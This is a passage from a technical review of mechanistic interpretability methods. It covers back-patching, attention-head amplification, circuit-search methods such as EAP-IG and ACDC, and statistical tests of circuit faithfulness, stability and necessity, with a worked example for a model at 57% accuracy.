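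Accuracy on images rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about 32% of the gap with text. The gains ranged from 0.3 points for Qwen2-7B-VL on recalling facts about people and landmarks to 17.8 points for Pixtral-12B on judging whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral. The researchers chose the layers that gave the best results, so the smallest gains could be due to selection. The largest gain is hard to dismiss because it is several times the sampling error for Pixtral's original accuracy of 69.7% on 245 images.

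### Revealed or added

Back-patching gives a model more computation than it normally has, which Biran and colleagues describe as allowing it more layers to finish. A correct answer after back-patching shows that the model's weights can produce the answer with extra processing, but not that the model had worked out the answer in the original run and failed to use it. Their experiment used only questions for which the model could recall both facts. Back-patching adds evidence that a shortage of suitable layers prevents the model from combining them.

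Biran and colleagues also tried to read the final answer from the internal states of the original run, and found it in 33% to 65% of the cases the model got wrong. This seems to be more direct evidence that the model had the answer but didn't use it. But their method, Patchscopes, inserts the state into a different prompt that asks the model to describe it, and lets the model continue. They tried many combinations of layers and sampled three continuations for each. The second run may therefore help produce the answer here too.

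Nikankin and colleagues tested the objection by back-patching the text versions of their tasks. Text needs no conversion into a text-like form, so any improvement there should come from the added computation alone. The gain was smaller for text than for images in roughly 79% of cases. This supports their explanation, but text accuracy often had little room to improve, including on the happy-or-sad task, where it was already 97% to 99% for all three models. For factual recall, where there was more room, text back-patching did better than image back-patching in over half the comparisons for two of the models.

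When the back-patching was repeated up to ten times, accuracy fell after the first round in all but one combination of model and task. More processing alone is therefore not enough, although accuracy could also have fallen because the repeatedly processed states no longer resembled anything the layers can handle.

One experiment avoids most of this problem because it runs no layer twice. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) gave models lines of Python code that needed one, two, three or four closing parentheses. GPT-2 XL was always right with one or two and never right with three or four. When the researchers multiplied the outputs of ten of its 1,200 attention heads by a constant between 1.1 and 2, accuracy on the longer sequences rose to about 100% and accuracy on the shorter ones did not change. Since a single setting worked for all four lengths, the model must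 already have had information that distinguishes them.

They conclude that the model contains sound mechanisms that less reliable ones outweigh. This is the best evidence in these studies that a model can fail a task while having a working mechanism for it. However, the researchers used the correct answers to choose the heads, and the test prompts differed from the training prompts only in a three-digit number. They acknowledge that such artificial data may exaggerate the effect. Still, amplifying heads can't produce just any ability. It left GPT-2 XL at 0% on addition and subtraction, and it did not get GPT-2 small to close four parentheses.

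In the same study, GPT-2 Medium reached about 100% on four parentheses when the researchers amplified ten well-chosen heads, but accuracy fell to 4% when they also amplified five heads from a circuit for the task. Those five heads do intermediate steps at earlier positions, and the rest of the model apparently depends on their outputs having the usual strength. So if amplifying a circuit doesn't improve a model, that is only weak evidence that the circuit is wrong.

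### Grouping prompts by mechanism

Zhang and colleagues separate prompts by correctness to evaluate circuits, which works well, but it is a worse way to choose prompts for a circuit search, even apart from the noise from lucky answers. The IOI errors came mostly from the same heads as the successes, and in a model like C a single detector produces both correct and incorrect answers. Grouping prompts by the mechanism the model uses would avoid these problems, if researchers could identify that mechanism.

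In the 2026 study that mixed addition with entity binding, Rai and colleagues give further evidence that one task can involve several mechanisms. They made 32 variants of four tasks, for example by asking about the first or the eighth object in a list, and found a separate circuit for each. They then tested each circuit on related variants. In only 43 of 136 pairs did both circuits work on the other's variant. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did.

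One method looks for differences between prompts' circuits without labels for the prompt variants. It calculates each edge's attribution score separately for every prompt, records which edges account for 99% of the prompt's total absolute score, and clusters prompts with similar edges. It then finds a circuit for each cluster. The method doesn't use information about whether the model answered correctly. On a mixture of IOI and sequence completion prompts in GPT-2 small, it produced seven clusters, each with prompts from only one task.

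The results were less clear for variants of the same task. The method largely separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither variant's circuit had worked on the other variant. In four of these pairs, the new circuits also clearly specialised in different variants, but random splits of the prompts produced a visible boundary in two of the seven. For the remaining 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random splits. Rai and colleagues sensibly treat the groups as hypotheses to test.

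Near chance, the groups would be even less reliable. Attribution scores for single prompts are noisy, and similar wording could put prompts in the same group even if the model had no mechanism for the task. A useful check would be to find a circuit for each group and measure its agreement with the model on new prompts, separately for right and wrong answers. A circuit that predicted both would be much more convincing than one that predicted only the right answers.

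GPT-2 small's errors on entity binding would be a good test of whether a circuit can explain wrong answers. Rai and colleagues left the model out of their circuit experiments on this task, and its accuracy is close to that of guessing among the listed objects, at 50.4% with two objects, 37.4% with three and 22.6% with five. With eight objects, however, its accuracy is 43.4% when the question is about the first object and only about 11% when it is about the fourth or seventh. Guessing would give 12.5% in every position. The model seems to favour the first object whatever the question, so its errors may follow a rule. Researchers could search for a circuit by comparing the first object's score with that of the object asked about, then test whether the circuit predicts the model's wrong answers on new lists.

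## Tests for a single circuit, and how far they can be trusted

A circuit search always returns a set of edges, so researchers need a way to tell whether those edges form a real mechanism or just happened to score highest. Statistical tests compare the circuit's score with the scores expected if some assumption, the null hypothesis, were true, so what a pass means depends on that assumption. None of the studies in this section was designed around near-chance tasks, so most of the conclusions here about weak models come from reasoning about the tests, not from experiments.

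### Five tests of a circuit

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) proposed three strict tests and two more flexible ones. The strict tests (equivalence, independence and minimality) assume that the circuit is ideal and pass it unless the data contradict this, so they are easier to pass when there are too few prompts. The paper did not measure how often a bad circuit passes equivalence or independence.

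The equivalence test compares the circuit's score with the full model's on each prompt. If the two are equally good, each should outscore the other about half the time. The tolerance was 10 percentage points, so a circuit passes if it outscores the model on 40% to 60% of prompts. This is a demanding test when the model is nearly always right. Suppose the model's margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a useless circuit produces unrelated noise with the same spread and an average of 0. That circuit would outscore a model with 99% accuracy on only 5% of prompts, and fail. But it would outscore a model with 57% accuracy on about 45% of prompts and pass, however many prompts the researcher used. It would pass for any model with accuracy below about 64%.

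The independence test involves ablating the circuit and checking whether the remaining model's scores are still related to the full model's. A permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the scores between prompts, shows how strong a relation could arise by luck. If the relation is no stronger than that, the circuit passes, which suggests that it contained all the task information. When accuracy is near chance, a good circuit can fail because the full and ablated models share a preference for one answer. Model D from the opening section always answers "true", but it scores that answer higher when the statement is true. Ablating the part that carries this signal leaves a model that scores +2 for "true" on everything. If the score is calculated as correct answer minus wrong answer, both models score high on true statements and low on false ones, so their scores are related and the circuit fails.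 Running the test separately on true and false statements would fix this.

The minimality test looks for unnecessary edges in a circuit. The researcher removes an edge and measures the average size of the change in the circuit's score, ignoring its direction. For comparison, they add a random path to the circuit and measure the effect of removing one of the path's edges, repeating this a thousand times or more. An edge counts as unnecessary if the data show that its effect is below the 90th percentile of the comparison effects. But an edge that raises the score on some prompts and lowers it on others, for no reason related to the task, can still count as necessary. In a near-chance model, passing shows that the edges affect the output, but they could do so by carrying noise.

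The true circuits of two networks compiled from programs passed all three strict tests. A circuit for induction, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, passed independence and minimality. The docstring circuit passed only minimality. The circuits in GPT-2 small for IOI and for completing a span of years failed all three. About 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and 50% of the other's could be removed with little loss of faithfulness. The IOI circuit failed even though GPT-2 small does IOI almost perfectly, so failing the strict tests is weak evidence against a circuit from a model that does its task poorly.

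The null hypothesis in the flexible tests (sufficiency and partial necessity) is instead that the circuit is no better than most random ones, so it passes only if the data refute this. Sufficiency compares how closely the circuit and 100 random circuits reproduce the model's scores. Shi and colleagues built the random circuits by adding paths from input to output until they had enough edges. A circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100 to support the claim, at the 5% level, that it beats at least 90% of random circuits. The IOI and years circuits did so even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges. But if a model's answers are noise, a circuit made of the noisiest edges would also reproduce more of the output than a random one, even on new prompts.

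The partial necessity test compares the damage from ablating the circuit with the damage from ablating random circuits of the same size. All four circuits in trained transformers passed when the random edges came from outside the circuit, but the docstring circuit failed when they came from the whole model. Strangely, for IOI and the years task, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating only the circuit when the replacement activations came from corrupted prompts. This didn't happen with zero ablation.

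Ablating only the circuit can do more damage than ablating everything, possibly because ablating everything gives the model's output on the corrupted prompt, which may be fairly neutral, while ablating only the circuit leaves components that push towards the wrong answer unopposed. This problem could be worse near chance, where the clean and corrupted outputs are already similar. Ablating everything then does little damage, so any partial ablation that upsets the balance between components can make the ablated ones look more important than they are.

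### What beating random circuits shows

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used random circuits on a larger scale. Their main task was a copying task in which a model sees five unrelated words followed by a target word, then ten distractors, then the five words again, and has to produce the target. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, in five conditions that differed in how common the words were, with three sets of prompts for each. Each of the 75 resulting circuits outperformed all 100 of its random counterparts.

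By the same formula as for randomised networks, a circuit that beats all of 100 random circuits has a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01. Beating all of 10 gives 1/11, or about 0.09, which is above the usual 5% threshold. A researcher needs at least 19 random circuits to reach 5%. Showing at the 5% level that a circuit beats at least 90% of random circuits, as in the sufficiency test, requires at least 29, because a circuit that beats exactly 90% would beat 28 in a row about 5.2% of the time.

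With 75 tests at p = 0.01, a strict correction for multiple testing would require about 1,500 random circuits per test. But if the circuits were no better than random, we would expect fewer than one of the 75 to come first, so the combined result is very strong evidence that the circuits as a group are better than random.

The smallest model, Pythia-70M, got 30% to 67% of the copying prompts right, depending on how common the words were, while the other models got at least 92.9%. Its circuits also beat all their random counterparts. This is evidence that the test works on a model that makes many mistakes, but not that it works near chance. The model has to produce the target from its whole vocabulary, so guessing would almost never succeed, and even 30% is far above chance.

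The result also depends on how the random circuits are chosen. Bayat Makou and colleagues gave theirs the same number of edges as the circuit being tested, but drew the edges from anywhere in the model without requiring them to connect. Many of those edges may do nothing because they aren't on a useful path from input to output. Random circuits built from complete paths, as in the sufficiency test, are harder to beat. Matching the number of edges in each layer, or the share that come from attention heads, would make the comparison stricter still.

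The evaluation also has to keep only the edges that the search selected. Some studies keep all of an attention head's outgoing edges if the circuit includes just one of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A weak circuit could therefore look strong because the test kept edges that weren't part of the circuit.

Even a perfect baseline of this kind tests only whether the chosen connections do more than others in the same model, not whether the model can do the task. A circuit for model C's detector of "not" would easily beat random circuits, with a correct p-value of 0.01, but this would not be evidence that C judges truth. The random circuits also don't come from a search, so a circuit that does can beat them on the prompts used for the search just by being the best of many combinations of noise.

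### Rerunning the search with shuffled answers

The missing control is to repeat the whole search with shuffled answers. The earlier suggestion, to shuffle the answers and rank the edges again, tests only the edge scores. To test the circuit itself, a researcher swaps the correct and wrong answers on a random half of the pairs in both the search set and the test set, finds a new circuit, and measures its average clean–corrupted difference on the test pairs. They repeat this 100 times and compare the real circuit's difference with the 100 shuffled ones. If the real difference is larger than all of them, the p-value is again about 0.01, but the null hypothesis is now that the correct answers are unrelated to how the model's scores change.

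The comparison should use the difference itself. Normalised faithfulness would be useless here because it divides by the model's average response, which shuffling brings close to zero. Each rerun has to repeat every choice that used the data. If the researcher tried ten circuit sizes and kept the best, every shuffled search should try the same ten and keep its best.

This control takes little extra compute for edge-ranking methods such as EAP-IG, because the researcher can reuse the attribution scores. Other searches would have to be rerun from scratch. The 75 ACDC searches took about 447 GPU-hours, so repeating each one 100 times would take about 44,700 GPU-hours.

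Shuffling the answers would also have no effect on those ACDC searches, because they chose edges to match the model's output without using the correct answers. These searches need a different control, such as corrupted prompts that change the wording but keep the answer. For example, "Paris is in France" could become "Rome is in Italy", which is also true, instead of "Paris is in Italy", which is false. If the search then finds a circuit with an equally large effect on the output, the original circuit may respond to changes in wording rather than to truth.

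### Stability under new samples and wordings

A circuit based on noise should change when the prompts change. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change for three tasks that models usually do well: IOI, subject-verb agreement and completing a span of years. They used EAP-IG to find circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. For each task and model, they made 100 bootstrap datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original dataset, with repeats allowed, and ran the search on each. They also ran it on new datasets of the same kind and on paraphrased prompts.

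They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The third column below converts this into the share of each circuit's edges that the other also contains, assuming the two circuits are the same size.

| Change to the prompts | Average Jaccard index | Edges in common | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
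|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.561 | 72% | 44% |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 88% | 30% |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 89% | 15% |

The paraphrase results leave out subject-verb agreement, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. Bootstrap samples gave less stable circuits than new datasets, which is odd. In theory, averages over bootstrap samples vary about as much as averages over new samples of the same size, so the experiments may have differed in some other way.

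Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a Jaccard index of 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Their average on standard tasks was well below this, so a near-chance circuit that misses the threshold isn't necessarily noise. The index also depends on circuit size, because larger circuits overlap more by chance. Two random circuits would have an index of about 0.18 if each contained 31% of a model's edges, about the size of the Pythia-70M copying circuits, and about 0.01 if each contained 2.8%, as in Pythia-1.4B. Repeated searches gave 0.80 for Pythia-70M and 0.39 for Pythia-1.4B.

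Part of the instability comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effects of edges exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. With EAP's approximate scores, it was often larger than the average. With 100 prompts, a standard deviation equal to the average isn't a serious problem, because the standard error is only 10% of the average. But an edge in a weak model might have an average effect of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the standard error with 100 prompts would then be as large as the effect.

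The search settings can matter even more. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the circuits that different versions of the method found for the years task had a Jaccard index as low as 0.086 with the median circuit. These circuits had only 10 to 33 edges, so a few different edges changed the index a lot. On IOI, the circuits from every setting disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so some of the instability is in circuits that a researcher should have rejected anyway.

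Bootstrap samples can also make noise look more stable than it is, because they all come from the same original prompts. Suppose every edge score is pure noise with equal variance, and a search keeps the top 1% by absolute value. Two searches on separate sets of prompts would share about 1% of their edges by chance. Two bootstrap searches would share about 10%, because their samples share some of the same random variation. For a near-chance task, it's safer to split the prompts in half and run a search on each half. Even then, edges with especially noisy scores may rank highly in both, so agreement between the halves doesn't show that the circuit does the task.

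### Known mechanisms and the wrong choice of circuit

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows the true circuit, so it's hard to tell whether a circuit that scores well is the true one. InterpBench is a benchmark of small, semi-synthetic transformers whose mechanisms are known. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used ten of its tasks, along with four language-model tasks with previously published circuits: IOI, the years task, docstrings and acronyms.

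They compared pairs of circuits of the same size on two measures. The first was faithfulness, measured by KL divergence on 100 validation prompts. The second was how often the circuit gave the model's answer, right or wrong, on 100 new prompts. For the years task, they used the circuit's accuracy as the second measure instead. A pair was misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the second measure. The table shows the results for circuits from four search methods, with replacement activations taken from other prompts. Edge-SP trains a mask over the edges.

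| Search method | Misranked pairs, language-model tasks | Average loss | Misranked pairs, InterpBench | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points | 7.2% | 0.32 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points | 2.5% | 0.11 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points | 8.4% | 0.34 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 points | 16.2% | 0.12 points |

The loss is how much worse the preferred circuit behaved than the other one in misranked pairs. Losses of under 2 points suggest that many of these mistakes were between circuits of nearly equal quality. If a circuit agrees with the model 98% of the time, the standard error of that rate is about 1.4 points on 100 independent prompts, so sampling error in the behavioural measure could explain some of the misrankings. Zero ablation was less reliable, with misranking rates of 38% to 44% on the language-model tasks and average losses of up to 11.75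 points.

Faithfulness was fairly reliable for comparing two circuits when one of them was the known mechanism. Geng and colleagues made alternatives to each InterpBench circuit by replacing between one edge and 75% of its edges. When they compared these with the original, the behaviourally worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 0% to 9.3% of comparisons, depending on the task. With zero ablation, however, this rate reached 77.2% on the worst task.

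However, a circuit can reproduce the model's answers without being the mechanism the model uses, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. On all ten InterpBench tasks, EAP-IG's circuits matched the model's answers on new prompts at least as often, on average, as the known circuit did, so good behaviour doesn't identify the known mechanism either. The misranking rates from Geng and colleagues therefore measure how often faithfulness ranks the worse-behaving circuit higher, not how often it ranks the wrong mechanism higher.

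The misrankings have been attributed partly to the replacement activations, which give the circuit inputs it would not normally receive. A test on 100 misranked pairs restored some of the full model's original activations outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, at least one of up to 50 attempts corrected the ranking on both the validation prompts and the new ones. This supports the explanation, but the restored activations can also supply information that the circuit doesn't compute. Applying the same procedure to correctly ranked pairs would show how easily it reverses any ranking.

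Circuits would probably be misranked more often near chance. Circuits for a weak task can differ very little in faithfulness, and when two answers are nearly tied, a small change can switch which one a circuit gives. A researcher who keeps the best-scoring circuit from several searches should treat the runners-up as serious alternatives, especially if their scores are within sampling error of the best.

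### Different circuits for the same task

Several different circuits could pass each of the tests described so far. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports two circuits in GPT-2 small that each get 100% on IOI with all edges outside the circuit set to zero. They have 1,158 and 1,289 edges but share only 96, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. The researchers found the pair by training a mask over the edges so that the model produced the right name, then training a second mask with a penalty for using the same edges. Over 20 runs, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy, but only 11 edges appeared in all of them.

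Both circuits in the pair also seem necessary. Removing either one left the rest of the model with about 46% accuracy, close to chance for a choice between two names. Yet 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained in the model after the first was removed. Either the 96 shared edges are critical to both, or the second circuit works only when the surrounding components are ablated. So a large loss of accuracy after ablating a circuit doesn't show that it is the only one that can do the task.

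The number of alternative circuits depends partly on what the circuit has to reproduce. When Edge Pruning was trained to give the right name on IOI, the least similar pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.064, compared with 0.340 when it had to match the model's full output distribution. Training for the right name allows any combination of edges that produces it, including combinations that the mask training may have partly constructed. Matching the full distribution rules out more of these, but it still doesn't leave a unique circuit.

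The researchers also found a path of three edges that by itself gets 86.7% accuracy on IOI. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Tests that remove one edge at a time would therefore miss how much these edges matter together. Guessing would give 50%, so with two edges removed, the model was systematically favouring the wrong name.

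Circuits with low overlap can still reflect the same mechanism. In most models in the copying study, circuits found with common words worked well on rare words, and vice versa, even though many edges differed. Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to use two different rules, and their method detected the difference. When accuracy is near chance, testing each circuit on the other's prompts is therefore more informative than counting shared edges.

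### An order of checks for a task at 57%

Suppose a model judges whether statements are true. A researcher has 2,000 pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, where the corrupted prompt replaces a true statement with a false one or the reverse. They use 1,000 pairs to search for a circuit and the other 1,000 to test it. The model gets 57% of the clean test prompts right.

The researcher should start with the chance level and a confidence interval. If half the test statements are true, chance is 50%, and the 95% interval for the model's accuracy is about 54% to 60%. In normalised accuracy, this is 0.08 to 0.20, so the model does slightly better than guessing. If the interval included chance, the answers would not be good evidence of ability, though the researcher could still continue in case the model is like model D. If 57% of the statements were true, always answering "true" would explain the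 score. If the statements came from a few templates, the interval should be wider.

The next quantity to check is the average difference between the model's scores on clean and corrupted prompts. Suppose the correct answer's logit minus the wrong one's averages +0.10 on the clean prompts and −0.10 on the corrupted ones, where "correct" always means the clean prompt's answer. The difference is 0.20. If its standard deviation across pairs is 1, its standard error is about 0.03 and its 95% interval is 0.14 to 0.26. With only 100 pairs, the interval would run from about 0 to 0.40. If the interval included zero, normalised faithfulness couldn't be interpreted and the search would have no clear overall response to trace. The remedy would be to use more pairs or a different contrast, since changing the search method wouldn't fix the problem.

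The researcher can now run the search and compare the circuit with an empty one and with 100 random ones of the same size. The empty circuit scores −0.10, the model's score on the corrupted prompts. A circuit that scores +0.06 recovers 0.16 of the 0.20 difference, for a faithfulness of 0.8. A circuit that scored no better than the empty one would have lost the signal, even if its output probabilities were close to the model's. If it beat the empty circuit but not the random ones, the top-ranked edges would be no better than edges chosen at random. The signal might be spread across the whole network, or the edge scores might be too noisy to locate it.

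Shuffling the answers tests whether the circuit's response is related to truth. If the circuit's differences also have a standard deviation of about 1, most of the 100 shuffled searches should produce circuits with an average difference within 0.06 of zero, so the real circuit's 0.16 would be unusually high. If many shuffled searches did as well, the researcher should discard the claim that the circuit performs the task. A circuit that beat the random ones but failed this test could still be a real part of the model, like the detector of "not" in model C, and a search with a different metric might be worthwhile. A circuit could also pass by using a shortcut based on wording, so the test set should balance obvious cues.

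To test whether the circuit is necessary, the researcher ablates it in the full model and measures the clean–corrupted difference on the test pairs. This avoids the floor effect that makes drops in accuracy hard to interpret. If the difference falls from 0.20 to 0.05, while ablating random circuits leaves it at about 0.18, the model depends on the circuit. If the difference barely falls, other components may have taken over, or the circuit may contain information that the model doesn't use. If ablating random circuits lowers the difference just as much, the model is fragile and the result isn't specific to the circuit. A difference well below zero suggests that the ablation left opposing components unbalanced, so the researcher should also report the result of ablating the whole model. Circuits for other tasks are another useful comparison, since Li and Subramani found that ablating them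 often did almost as much damage.

The next test is how often the circuit reproduces the model's errors. The model makes 430 errors on the test set, enough to measure agreement to within about 5 percentage points. Suppose the circuit matches 85% of the model's right answers but only 60% of its errors. The circuit's accuracy would be about 66%, higher than the model's 57%, so it would be an incomplete explanation of the model's behaviour. It might still carry a signal that other components override, as in model D, or the search might have constructed some of the ability. Construction is less likely here, because the full model's scores already move in the right direction.

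Finally, the researcher repeats the search on each half of the search set and tests both circuits on the held-out pairs. If the circuits share few edges but both recover most of the 0.20 difference, the mechanism may be real, but the researcher shouldn't claim that either set of edges is the only one responsible. If only one circuit works, 500 pairs are probably too few for a reliable search. If neither works, the original result may have been due to chance, or the signal may be too weak to find with half the data. Searching with more pairs would help distinguish these explanations. Testing the circuit on paraphrased prompts would show whether it depends on the original wording. If it fails there while the full model still responds correctly, it describes how the model handles one template rather than how it distinguishes true statements from false ones.
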